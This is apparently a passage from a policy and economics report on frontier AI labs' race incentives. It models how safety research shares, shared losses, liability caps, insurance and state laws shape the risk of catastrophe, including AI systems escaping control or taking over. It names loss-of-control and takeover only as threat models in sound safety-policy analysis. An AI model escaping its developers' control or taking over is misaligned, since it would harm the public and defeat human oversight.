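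The same is true of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September. Gan lists its four layers:

- internal controls that monitor what a company's models can do and how well they follow human intentions
- an internal team that checks that the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
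- an independent committee of the board that oversees the results

The Accord is voluntary, has no penalties and sets no limit on the speed of development. The signatories left open whether it should become law.

Rival companies were therefore willing to sign the same promise within weeks of Amodei's first essay, at least when it left each of them free to go as fast as before. In Gan's model, this freedom matters. If the audits led every lab to raise its safety research from 5 to 25 percent of its computing power, the labs would also raise their capability research from 50 to 75 percent, because safer systems make speed less risky for them. The chance of a catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 percent, but it would fall to 4 percent if a common rule also held back their capability research. Gan does not try to measure how well the audits would work.

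Companies kept releasing models after the September essay. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days later and Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, as Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out. Mowshowitz's *AI #195*, written on 19 November, also lists new models from OpenAI and Google. This is only weak evidence that the companies ignored their own call, because they may have trained many of the November models before September.

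METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, after a series of incidents. Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model, the first and most expensive stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei as saying that no incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted better security and alignment first. Amodei considers six weeks substantial because leading American companies are rarely more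 than a few months ahead of one another.

Along with the delay, dozens of engineers have moved from capability work to safety, security and monitoring, and more than 100 others are following, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Smaller research runs continue and will make up for part of the lost time.

Neither company presented its pause as a response to the other's. Hours after Amodei announced the delay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people, and common capability thresholds that developers could cross only after showing that their safeguards were good enough. They did not offer a matching delay, and they did not say where the thresholds should be or who would enforce them.

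They did write that the September pause had come "at a real competitive cost" and that OpenAI was making such decisions without knowing whether other labs had comparable standards. OpenAI has since started publishing its models' perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text, to give developers a common measure of progress.

Anthropic will also do much less alone than it wants everyone to do. It now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build later ones, according to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. Tech Trenches notes that Amodei wants Congress to make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days. The difference fits the waiting example, in which a developer accepts more restraint when it knows its rival is bound too.

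An earlier episode may be the clearest sign of how rivals respond. In October, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up much of a lead of several months. If he is right, the other companies used those months to catch up. Neither that delay nor the six-week one fully tests the theory, because Anthropic stayed in the race both times, and no company has yet given up the prize to see whether the others would too.

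Outsiders also have trouble checking these pauses. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day that pretraining starts, and that Anthropic alone decides when it is ready. The delay is probably genuine, because the company had already told investors in a filing of 26 October, before its stock market listing, that it had put off a new model for more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. But a competitor deciding whether to match a delay would want to see it happening.

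Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, suggest a way to make restraint visible. Companies would regularly disclose how they divide their computing power between research, customers and safety, and an independent auditor would verify the figures. Developers could then agree to move computing power away from capability research and check whether the others had. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 would delay a rapid, AI-driven acceleration of AI research by about a year. They think this is probably not enough to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the year to set up something more durable.

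## How safety effort changes with the part of the loss a developer bears

Few disasters would hurt only the developer responsible or hurt every developer equally. If one company's system caused a week-long power cut, its rivals might face inspections and lose some customers, but they would probably stay in business. A rival's loss, h, would then be more than zero but less than the responsible developer's loss, a.

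### When a careful rival loses part of its earnings

The supplement to *To regulate or not* extends the developer-only model with γ (gamma), the fraction of its earnings that a safe rival loses when an unsafe developer has a disaster. The unsafe developer still loses everything it has earned in the race. The rival loses nothing at γ = 0 and everything at γ = 1.

In a short race, γ hardly matters. The unsafe developer takes the prize, so its careful rival has only its income from the rounds to lose. With the numbers used earlier, that income is 0.6 a round, while the prize is worth 100 a round. As γ goes from 0 to 1, the risk above which safe development spreads rises only from 0.775 to 0.777.

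The effect is this small because γ applies only to earnings from the race. If the unsafe developer also lost a sum equal to the prize in a disaster, the threshold would be 0.33, as calculated earlier. If the safe rival lost the same sum, the threshold would rise to 0.47.

In a long race, almost all the earnings come from the rounds, so γ matters more. With the same numbers and nobody checking for unsafe work, two safe developers earn 1 each per round and two unsafe ones earn 2. A developer that starts out safe and then copies its rival also earns 2 against an unsafe one, because it stops being safe after the first round. It keeps those earnings with probability 1 − γp, where p is the risk of disaster, while the unsafe developer keeps its own with probability 1 − p. In an evenly mixed population, the copying strategy spreads when

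1 + 2(1 − γp) > 2(1 − p) + 2(1 − p).

The left side is the sum of a copier's payoffs against another copier and against an unsafe developer, and the right side is the same sum for an unsafe developer. The condition simplifies to p > 1/(4 − 2γ).

| Fraction of earnings a safe rival loses, γ | Risk above which copying the rival spreads | Risk above which always being safe spreads |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.64 |
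| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.74 |

Unsafe development therefore survives at higher levels of danger when the loss is shared. Developers in this model imitate whoever earns more, and a larger γ lowers the earnings of developers who face unsafe rivals but leaves the unsafe developers' earnings unchanged. Checks on unsafe work have the opposite effect. If a regulator caught each unsafe developer in half the rounds, the copying threshold at γ = 1 would fall from 0.50 to 0.33.

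Han and colleagues conclude that shared risk improves "social welfare" in a long race, because it lets more developers cut corners at levels of risk where all of them earn more by doing so. But their measure of welfare leaves out the public. A disaster that reaches other developers probably also reaches the public, and the public could easily lose more than the developers gain.

The rise from 0.25 to 0.50 also depends on an odd feature of the model's payoffs, in which two unsafe developers never hurt each other, whatever the value of γ. If each instead ran its own independent risk and either disaster wiped out both, two unsafe developers would keep their earnings with probability (1 − p)². Copying would then spread once the risk exceeded 0.29, compared with 0.50 if each lost only from its own disasters.

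When payoffs treat all unsafe developers alike, sharing the loss makes developers more careful in a long race. A developer that cuts corners provokes its rival into doing the same, and then faces two possible disasters instead of one. In the one-off race between two developers, a larger h lowered safety because neither could respond to the other's carelessness.

### A lab that counts a third of the danger

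Gan assumes that a catastrophe at any lab destroys every lab's business, but that each lab cares only about its own. With N equal labs, a lab that makes a catastrophe more likely bears 1/N of the labs' combined loss. This would be its internalized share if the catastrophe harmed only the labs.

The model covers a takeoff period, in which AI advances from automating machine learning engineering to outperforming human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses a fixed share of its computing power for capability research. It always spends 5 percent on safety research and uses the rest to serve customers. A lab can therefore make a catastrophe less likely only by doing less capability research and finishing the takeoff later.

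Slowing down takes a large cut in research because computing power doubles every six months and halving the share used for research reduces the pace by only about 30 percent. A lab that cuts that share from 50 to 25 percent finishes in about 22 months instead of 18.

The danger comes from using a powerful system and from training a stronger one. Safety research reduces both. In Gan's calibration, a year of it at the 5 percent share cuts all later danger by almost two thirds. Delay gives safety knowledge time to build up, but it also adds months of exposure at each level of capability. The monthly dangers add up to a cumulative hazard, H, and the chance of a catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

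Gan's "value of a month" is the drop in cumulative hazard from one more month of delay. At a research share of 50 percent, it is 0.083, so if every lab arrived a month later, the chance of a catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 73 percent.

### What a month of delay must be worth

Each lab compares this benefit with what it would lose by delaying a month. A lab's hurdle is the smallest value of a month at which it would accept the delay.

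Under a common rule, all the labs slow down together, so no lab's chance of winning the prize changes. The only loss from a month of delay is that profits arrive later, which lowers their present value by about 0.25 percent at a discount rate r of 3 percent a year. The labs as a group therefore accept any month of delay that lowers cumulative hazard by at least 0.0025.

A lab that slows down alone gets less safety from a month's delay than if all the labs slowed down, because its system produces only 1/N of the hazard. Without a contest for the prize, it would accept the delay if V/N were at least r, where V is the value of a month. With three labs, V must be at least 3r, or 0.75 percent.

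The contest adds another cost. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by e^κ, or about 1.08 with κ = 0.075. When three labs are level, arriving a month earlier raises one lab's chance of winning by 1.7 percentage points. The prize, B, is worth three times the business that a lab keeps whether or not it wins. With a one-in-three chance of the prize, a level lab expects to earn twice the value of that business, and the extra 1.7 points raise this expectation by 2.5 percent. For N level labs, the increase is κ(N − 1)π/N, where π is the prize's share of everything the labs could earn, here one half.

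A racing lab therefore gains 0.25 + 2.5 = 2.75 percent by arriving a month earlier, and weighs this gain against a third of the hazard. It stops slowing down when

V/N = r + κ(N − 1)π/N,

which gives a hurdle of V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π, or about 8.3 percent.

| What the labs do | Part of its own hazard each lab counts | Gain from arriving a month earlier | Hurdle for a month of delay | Research share | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
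|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | One third | 2.75% | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Race, but count all the hazard they add | All | 2.75% | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Choose separately, with no contest | One third | 0.25% | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Follow a common rule | All | 0.25% | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Computing power would have grown almost 3,000-fold by month 69, so even with a research share of 0.06 percent, the labs would be using more than three times as much computing power for research as they would at the start of a full-speed race. A foreign rival might not allow such a long wait. If the common rule could delay the labs by at most 12 months, the best research share would be 7.7 percent and the chance of a catastrophe would be 47 percent.

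A lab's hurdle is the gain from arriving a month earlier divided by the part of the hazard it counts. A lab that counted 55 percent of the hazard instead of a third would have a hurdle of 5 percent. It would spend 11 percent of its computing power on research, and the chance of a catastrophe would be 53 percent. While the race continues, a lab would choose the pace of the common rule only if it gave a catastrophe eleven times the weight of the labs' combined loss. Making a lab pay for harm to outsiders could add that weight in principle, but in the model a catastrophe already takes everything the lab has, so it would have nothing left to pay with.

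Each lab would race just as fast if a rival's catastrophe did not hurt it. Every lab's system here is dangerous whether or not the lab wins the prize, so a lab cannot protect itself from its rivals' systems by hurrying. A developer in the two-developer race could do so by winning, because only the winner's system could fail. If each lab lost its business only in its own catastrophe, and the odds of winning stayed the same, the racing hurdle would still be 8.3 percent. The labs' joint hurdle would rise from 0.25 to 0.75 percent, because speeding up would no longer endanger their competitors.

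The labs' behaviour still depends on the loss-to-prize ratio, a/B. The loss in a catastrophe is the business a lab would have kept anyway, not counting its chance of the prize, and it equals a third of the prize in the baseline. Gan also varies the size of the prize while keeping the contest equally sensitive to speed.

| Own loss divided by the prize, a/B | Research share when racing | Chance of catastrophe |
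|---|---|---|
| 1/9 | 95% (the maximum) | 81% |
| 1/3 | 50% | 75% |
| 1 | 8.4% | 49% |

### Why the contest gets 91 percent or 39 percent of the blame

Catastrophe risk is 75 percent under racing, 69 percentage points higher than under the common rule. The gap arises because labs compete for the prize and because each lab counts only a third of the hazard it adds. Removing the contest first lowers the risk to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap. If the labs first start counting all the hazard they add, the risk falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest then closes the remaining 27 points, or 39 percent of the gap. Gan also reports the average of the contest's two shares, 65 percent.

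The answers differ because the forces multiply. Removing the contest divides the racing hurdle by eleven, and counting all the hazard divides it by three. Research falls steeply at first as the hurdle drops, from 50 percent at a hurdle of 8.3 to 3.1 percent at 2.75. Either change alone would produce most of the total fall in research, so most of the fall is attributed to whichever change comes first.

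The contest matters less when the danger is lower. Gan repeats the calculation with a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, which is closer to some forecasters' estimates.

| | 75% at full speed | 25% at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Racing hurdle | 8.3% | 1.7% |
| Chance of catastrophe under a common rule | 6% | 4% |
| Research share without the contest | 0.33% | 5.2% |
| Research share if labs count all the hazard they add | 3.1% | 3.1% |
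| Part of the gap the contest explains, removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Part of the gap the contest explains, removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two orders | 65% | 44% |

In the 25 percent scenario, making labs count all the hazard they add slows them more than ending the race for market leadership would. A policymaker who thinks the danger is lower would therefore have more reason to work on who bears the loss from a catastrophe and less reason to work on the race.

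### More labs, and labs that share their findings

Adding labs raises the hurdle because each lab counts a smaller part of the hazard and has more rivals to take the prize from. With two labs, the hurdle is 5.0 percent, research takes 11 percent of computing power and the chance of a catastrophe is 53 percent. With four labs, the hurdle is 10.6 percent and the labs race at the maximum research share of 95 percent, which raises the chance of a catastrophe to 81 percent.

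These figures assume that five labs working at a given speed are together no more dangerous than two. Gan also tries assuming that each new lab adds its own danger. The hurdle is then 7.5 percent with two labs, 8.3 with three, 8.0 with four and 7.5 with five, so individual labs may slow down slightly as the field grows. The total risk still rises with every lab up to five, the largest number Gan tries. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that splitting an industry among more firms raises the risk, although their firms divide a fixed pool of resources between speed and safety, while each new lab in Gan's model brings its own computing power.

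Open source removes both forces in the ideal case where every lab publishes its capability findings immediately. All the labs then work from the same frontier, so none can get ahead and the contest disappears. Each lab's research moves that frontier only 1/N as much as if all the labs did the same. The lab therefore gets 1/N of the benefit of arriving sooner and adds 1/N of the danger. These fractions cancel, leaving the common rule's hurdle of 0.25 percent. If the contest ended but the labs kept separate systems, the hurdle would be 0.75 percent, because each lab would still get the full benefit of its own speed while counting a third of the danger.

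Real open-source releases would slow the labs less than they do in the model. Gan notes that a delay before publication gives the publisher a head start, that labs can keep some research private, and that foreign rivals can read whatever the labs publish. The model also considers only the danger from systems that escape their developers' control, so it leaves out the harm people might do with published findings.

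AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) applies the same incentive more narrowly. It proposes requiring labs to spend a minimum share of their computing power on safety research and publish the results. A lab that secretly used this computing power for capability work would bear all of the downside but share the benefit with its competitors, so it would have little reason to cheat. The labs would still compete, because they could keep the rest of their research private.

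### How much the numbers can support

Gan assumes that racing labs spend 50 percent of their computing power on research and chooses the strength of the contest to make this an equilibrium, so the calibration does not measure how hard labs race. The value of a month at that speed is 8.3 percent. Discounting and the uncounted hazard explain 0.75 percent, and Gan attributes the rest to the contest. That remainder would also include any other reason to hurry, such as national rivalry or a founder's ambition.

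The 25 percent scenario shows how little is known about this remainder. In the 75 percent scenario, a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. To keep the labs at the same speed when the danger is lower, Gan has to reduce that multiplier to about 1.1. But customers' reasons for choosing the first lab would not change just because a catastrophe was less likely. If the multiplier stayed at 2.5 in the 25 percent scenario, the formulas imply that the labs would race at the maximum research share and reach a catastrophe risk of about 29 percent.

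If the full-speed risk is below about 12 percent, discounting and the uncounted hazard are enough to push the labs' research share past 50 percent, even without a contest. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5 to 10 percent. Labs that shared this view would race even if the prize did not depend on speed, and abolishing the contest would not bring their research share below 50 percent.

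The assumed research share matters much less. If racing labs' share were 75 percent instead of 50, the catastrophe risk would be 79 percent, and removing the contest first would account for 92 percent of the gap. At 25 percent, the risk would be 66 percent, and the contest, again removed first, would account for 90 percent of the gap. Estimates of the real share in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) range widely. OpenAI spent about three quarters of its computing budget on research and development in 2024 and about half in 2025. Anthropic's accounts imply that at least 73 percent of its spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than serving paying customers, although this includes free users and internal use.

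The AI Futures Project gave its figures for the catastrophe risk and the 18-month takeoff only "for the sake of example" and described itself as highly uncertain. In its example, outside risk assessments lower the risk to about 40 percent. Gan treats that 40 percent as the result of a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff, and uses it to work out how fast safety research reduces danger. If safety research achieved nothing, delay would only add months of exposure, and labs would not slow down whether they were racing or following a common rule.

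If the takeoff period were shorter than about 13 months, no contest strength would make 50 percent research an equilibrium, and the labs would race at the maximum share if the contest kept its baseline strength. Removing the contest first would still close about 91 percent of the gap for every takeoff length from 9 to 36 months.

The labs in Gan's model also each choose a single research share and never respond to each other, unlike the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model. The racing figures may therefore be too pessimistic for labs that can see what their rivals are doing.

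Gan fixes the share of computing power that goes to safety research at 5 percent. The labs' payoffs leave out customers' payments, so a lab free to choose its safety share would move computing power from customers to safety without lowering its payoff, whereas real labs need the revenue. Gan therefore imposes higher safety shares. At 10 percent, the labs raise their research share to 59 percent, and the risk falls only to 67.5 percent. If safety research becomes 25 percent more productive, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 percent at the same speed, but the labs speed up and it falls only to 66 percent.

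The companion paper on computing power suggests what the labs could achieve if they did not hurry. In its model, a regulator holds capability research at 50 percent and takes the extra computing power for safety from customers. A constant safety share of 14.8 percent lowers the risk from 75 to 58 percent. Using more than a third of computing power for safety at the start and less later lowers it to 51 percent, with no delay and the same loss to customers. Early safety work is more effective because the knowledge it produces protects every later system, and because customers lose less while computing power is still small.

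People outside the labs would probably want less risk than the common rule's 6 percent. Jones (2025) estimates in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* that an average person would pay about 100,000 dollars to avoid a 1 percent risk of death, which comes to 34 trillion dollars for 340 million Americans.

Suppose the labs' businesses and the prize were together worth 10 trillion dollars. At the pace of the common rule, finishing a month earlier would gain the labs 25 billion dollars and add about a quarter of a percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe. If the catastrophe killed everyone, that extra risk would cost Americans about 8 trillion dollars at Jones's rate, more than 300 times what the labs gain. A loss of control might kill far fewer people, which would lower the figure, and counting other countries would raise it. Users would also benefit from getting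 the new systems sooner, but to outweigh that cost, the extra month would have to be worth more to them than a fifth of annual US output.

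## What law, insurance and bankruptcy make a developer pay

The labs in Gan's model give no weight to harm outside the race. A real developer may have to pay for some of that harm, which increases a, its own loss. Victims can sue for damages and governments can impose fines. Insurers can raise the developer's premiums, and regulators can revoke its permission to operate.

Of damages, fines, insurance premiums and bans, only damages normally grow in proportion to the harm. A fine usually has a fixed ceiling or depends on the company's revenue. A premium depends on the claims an insurer expects, and the company pays it even if nothing goes wrong. A ban costs the company its future earnings, which may be much more or much less than the harm it did.

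### From damage to own loss

A simple formula gives the loss a developer can expect if its system causes a disaster:

expected own loss = (chance that a court makes it pay) × (the smaller of the damages and the company's value) + lost business.

The company's value here means what it is worth after its customers have left, because a court can collect only what remains. For an AI company, this could be far below its stock market value, much of which reflects hopes of winning the race.

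In a hypothetical example, a company is worth $105 billion, not counting its chance of winning the prize. A disaster would cost it $5 billion of business, leaving $100 billion for victims to claim, and there is a 50% chance that a court makes it pay. The total damage is the harm to outsiders plus the lost business.

| Harm to outsiders (billion dollars) | Total damage M | Expected own loss a | Internalized share a/M |
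|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 | 10 | 67% |
| 100 | 105 | 55 | 52% |
| 1,000 | 1,005 | 55 | 5.5% |
| 10,000 | 10,005 | 55 | 0.55% |

The company's expected loss stops growing once the harm exceeds 100 billion dollars, so the company takes no more care to avoid a ten-trillion-dollar disaster than a hundred-billion-dollar one. If the prize is 500 billion dollars, the loss-to-prize ratio is 0.02 in the first row and 0.11 in the others. In the invented two-developer race, under developer-only risk, those ratios give safety levels of 0.27 and 0.35.

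Making liability certain would raise the expected loss in the last three rows to 105 billion dollars and the safety level to 0.42. Legal reform could raise either figure further only by reaching beyond the company's own assets.

### The judgment-proof problem

Lawyers call a defendant "judgment-proof" if it owns too little to pay what a court awards. The economist Steven Shavell showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that such a company can spend too little on preventing harm it could not pay for.

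Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes, however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less care than the court thinks it should have.

Suppose a company worth 100 billion dollars could spend 1.5 billion to cut the chance of a trillion-dollar disaster from 2 to 1 percent. The precaution would prevent 10 billion dollars of expected harm. Under strict liability, the company can lose at most the 100 billion it is worth, so the precaution saves it only 1 billion dollars in expected liability, and the company doesn't take it. Under negligence, a company that takes the required precaution owes nothing even if the disaster happens. The precaution then saves it 2 percent of 100 billion, or 2 billion dollars, which is more than the precaution costs.

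In this example, the company must be worth 150 billion dollars before strict liability makes it careful, but only 75 billion under negligence. Shavell likewise found that negligence keeps companies careful at lower levels of wealth. This advantage depends on courts knowing which precautions to require, and they have little information about that for the newest AI systems. Negligence also gives a company no reason to slow down once it has met the standard.

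The cap that bankruptcy puts on damages matters most for companies that are behind in the race. A 100-billion-dollar judgment would cost a start-up worth 5 billion dollars only 5 billion. The trailing team already has the stronger reason to cut safety in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, and bankruptcy law adds to it. A large company can also limit its exposure by putting a risky project into a subsidiary with few assets, since courts seldom make a parent company pay a subsidiary's debts.

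In bankruptcy, lenders with a claim on particular assets, such as data centres, collect from those assets before victims do, so victims may get much less than the company was worth. The owners lose everything however much victims recover, and the owners' loss is what counts toward a.

### Why a court might not make the developer pay

A victim who sues for negligence has to show that the developer was careless and that its carelessness caused the harm. Either can be hard to prove when the developer, the business using the system and the person giving it instructions all contributed. Some harms are also spread across so many people that no single victim has much reason to sue.

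A developer would pay nothing after a disaster that killed nearly everyone or destroyed the legal system, because there would be no one left to bring a case or no court to hear it. A government that builds its own system can also usually claim immunity in foreign courts. In these cases the developer's only loss is the harm it suffers from the disaster itself, as in models of shared risk.

### European liability and fines

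The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, it applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, so the old rules still cover AI models released before then. The law firm Reed Smith notes that the directive explicitly makes software and AI subject to strict product liability, which companies cannot exclude or limit by contract. DataGuidance's *EU* (2024) points out that, under one recital, the law should treat the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer.

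Victims can claim for personal injury and for damage to property or data. EUbusiness reports that there will always be a company inside the EU for them to claim against, even if the product came from elsewhere. That removes one way for a foreign developer to avoid paying.

The directive still covers only damage to natural persons, meaning people and not companies. If an AI system shut down a hospital's record systems, an injured patient could claim under the directive, but the hospital would have to use another law to recover its own losses.

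Victims must also prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, though courts can presume either one when it is likely and technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. A developer can escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This could be a strong defence for a new kind of failure in a frontier model, but member states may restrict it.

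The EU AI Act adds fines for developers of general-purpose models of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. For banned uses of AI, the maximum is 7 percent or 35 million euros. A developer with revenue of 50 billion dollars could therefore be fined up to 1.5 billion dollars for breaking the rules on general-purpose models. Such a fine would not grow with the damage, but the European Commission can impose it before any disaster happens and without proof that anyone was harmed.

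### What American states require

Illinois and New York have passed laws on catastrophic risk from frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones. Both laws define it as the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. Their fines are tiny compared with damage on that scale.

Illinois's governor signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026. It requires developers with annual revenue above 500 million dollars to publish a safety framework and have an outsider audit their compliance from 2028. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe it as the first state law to make developers hire an independent auditor every year.

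A developer that fails to publish the required documents, skips the audit, fails to report a serious incident or breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the state's attorney general can bring the case. If a disaster did $1 billion of damage, the maximum fine would be 0.1% of the damage for a first violation and 0.3% for a later one.

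New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* sets the same maximum fines as Illinois. Amendments had cut them from 10 million and 30 million dollars, according to AI Law Wiki. The act also leaves a developer free to argue that somebody else was responsible for the harm.

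Neither law lets victims sue over a violation, but both leave victims' rights under existing law untouched, so an ordinary lawsuit remains the main way to make a developer pay for a large harm. The documents these laws require may make such lawsuits easier to win, because a victim could point to a published safety promise that the developer broke. The requirement may also tempt developers to promise less.

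Illinois and New York both prohibit large developers from operating a frontier model without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee. The statement mainly identifies the company, its owners and its contacts. The penalty for not filing is 1,000 dollars a day in Illinois, or 365,000 dollars a year, and Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026) gives the same daily figure for New York. Neither filing requirement lets officials stop a developer because its system is dangerous, so the loss of permission to operate adds almost nothing to the cost a developer bears under these laws.

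According to the law firm Pillsbury, an early version of California's SB 813 would have given developers with certified systems a defence against some civil claims. An analysis for the California Legislature called it a "shield against liability". The text signed on 9 September 2026, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, has no such shield.

Under the signed law, audits are voluntary, and failing to meet one of the law's standards does not by itself make a developer liable. If a victim sues, an audit under those standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action", so a developer can use a good audit as evidence of care but still lose. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's sponsor, says the law takes effect on 1 January. The state agency has until 2028 to set the requirements for auditors, so the effect on lawsuits may be slow to appear.

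The original idea of a shield also appeared in Illinois, where the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), a bill introduced in February, proposed that developers who publish safety documents should not be liable for critical harms unless they caused them intentionally or recklessly. In the formula, such a rule reduces the chance of paying for carelessness short of recklessness to near zero, leaving lost business as the developer's only cost.

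### Insurers are excluding AI

Insurance lowers a developer's loss after a disaster because the insurer pays. If the company in the illustrative example had full cover for a 100-billion-dollar harm, its expected loss would fall from 55 to 5 billion dollars. Its incentive to be careful would then depend on the premium. An insurer can restore that incentive by charging careful companies less, but only if it can observe their precautions. Otherwise it charges every company the same, which weakens the incentive.

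Insurers are mostly trying to avoid the risk at the moment. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, published optional exclusions for generative AI. According to National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave*, the broadest removes cover for injury, property damage and advertising claims from general liability policies, another removes only advertising claims, and a third applies to products and completed work. Many leading insurers have filed to attach them, according to National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers*.

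The same article quotes a Berkley insurance exclusion for any claim arising from the "use, deployment, or development" of AI by anyone. The exclusion may not hold up, because its definition of AI could include predictive text and courts interpret ambiguous exclusions against the insurer. Lucas (2026) writes in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* that the exclusions are also spreading to professional liability policies and that most of the brokers' clients have not checked their cover.

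Many of these exclusions affect businesses that use AI more than the companies that build it. A hospital without cover may bear the loss itself or demand that the developer promise to pay. The exclusion raises the developer's own loss only in the second case.

The largest developers would buy more insurance than they can get. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that insurers who specialise in AI put the leading companies' potential liabilities in the tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars. These insurers sell AI cover, so they have a reason to give large figures. The reinsurer Munich Re offers up to $50 million of cover for errors by AI models. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, says developers would buy billions of dollars of cover but nobody sells it.

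This shortage has mixed effects on safety. Uninsured developers bear more of the loss from their own mistakes, up to the value of the company, but they also avoid the tests that insurers often run before covering an AI system. Some people in the industry want the US government to pay claims above some level. Unless developers paid a fair price for this backstop, it would move losses from them to taxpayers and lower the internalized share.

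### Compulsory insurance

A law could require developers to buy enough insurance to cover the harm they might do. This could remove the limit that bankruptcy puts on what a developer pays, because the premium would reflect even the harm that the company could never pay for itself. In the earlier example, a policy covering the full trillion dollars would cost about 20 billion dollars a year at a 2 percent annual chance of disaster and 10 billion at 1 percent. The company would spend 1.5 billion on the precaution to save 10 billion in premiums.

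In 2005, Shavell compared compulsory insurance with a rule that companies must hold a minimum amount of assets. Compulsory insurance works well if insurers can see how careful their customers are, but can make matters worse otherwise. A minimum asset rule strengthens the incentive to take care, but it can also keep out small companies whose work would do more good than harm.

The main obstacle to requiring insurance for frontier AI is that nobody sells enough cover. Munich Re's 50 million dollars would cover 0.005 percent of a trillion-dollar harm. Insurers also have no record of past catastrophes to price from, so premiums might reflect their anxiety more than a developer's precautions. Requiring cover that does not exist would amount to a ban. Some supporters may want that, but a legislature should probably decide on a ban openly. A requirement set at what the market can supply would bring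 in the insurers' testing without much effect on a.

### The nuclear model

The United States faced a similar shortage when private companies began to build nuclear power stations, and Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act. Under the current rules, the operator of a large reactor must buy $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident does more damage than that, every reactor operator in the country pays a share of the excess in yearly instalments, up to about $166 million per reactor.

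With around 95 reactors taking part, the two layers total a little over 16 billion dollars. The operators owe nothing beyond that. The act leaves Congress to decide how to compensate any remaining victims. In 2024 Congress extended the scheme to 2065.

The act guarantees victims more money than one bankrupt company could provide, and it spares them some arguments over fault. But a cap of $16 billion would limit compensation to 1.6 percent of the damage from a trillion-dollar disaster. It would also reduce the maximum loss for any developer worth more than $16 billion.

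The second layer also makes competitors pay, so it raises the rival's loss, h, as well as the responsible developer's. This helps compensate victims but deters carelessness less than making the careless developer pay the whole bill. In the invented race, a bill worth 0.4 of the prize gives a safety level of 0.54 if the careless developer pays all of it, but 0.30 if the two developers split it.

That calculation leaves out the reason companies have to inspect one another when they must pay for one another's accidents. The US nuclear industry set up its own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, in 1979, though the accident at Three Mile Island that year and the fear of stricter regulation would also explain that. Frontier AI also has only a handful of developers. If five of them split a bill of 16 billion dollars, each would owe 3.2 billion, which is far more than a reactor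 operator's share but small compared with what a leading AI company hopes to win.

### Punishing near misses

Law professor Gabriel Weil proposes another way around the cap in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He calls a risk uninsurable if the disaster would be too large for anyone to pay for, or would leave no court to order payment. Since courts can't collect after such a disaster, he wants them to award punitive damages when a smaller accident shows that a developer was running that kind of risk. He also supports strict liability for the most dangerous systems and insurance requirements that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities.

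The size of the extra payment depends on how many smaller accidents happen for each disaster. Suppose careless deployment causes 1,000 accidents, each doing 100 million dollars of damage, for every disaster that does 1 trillion dollars of harm for which nobody can collect damages. An extra 1 billion dollars per accident would make developers pay for the disaster in advance. If there were only ten accidents per disaster, the extra payment would have to be 100 billion dollars per accident, and the first one could bankrupt the company. The proposal works best when smaller accidents are frequent, and it does nothing if the first serious failure is the catastrophe.

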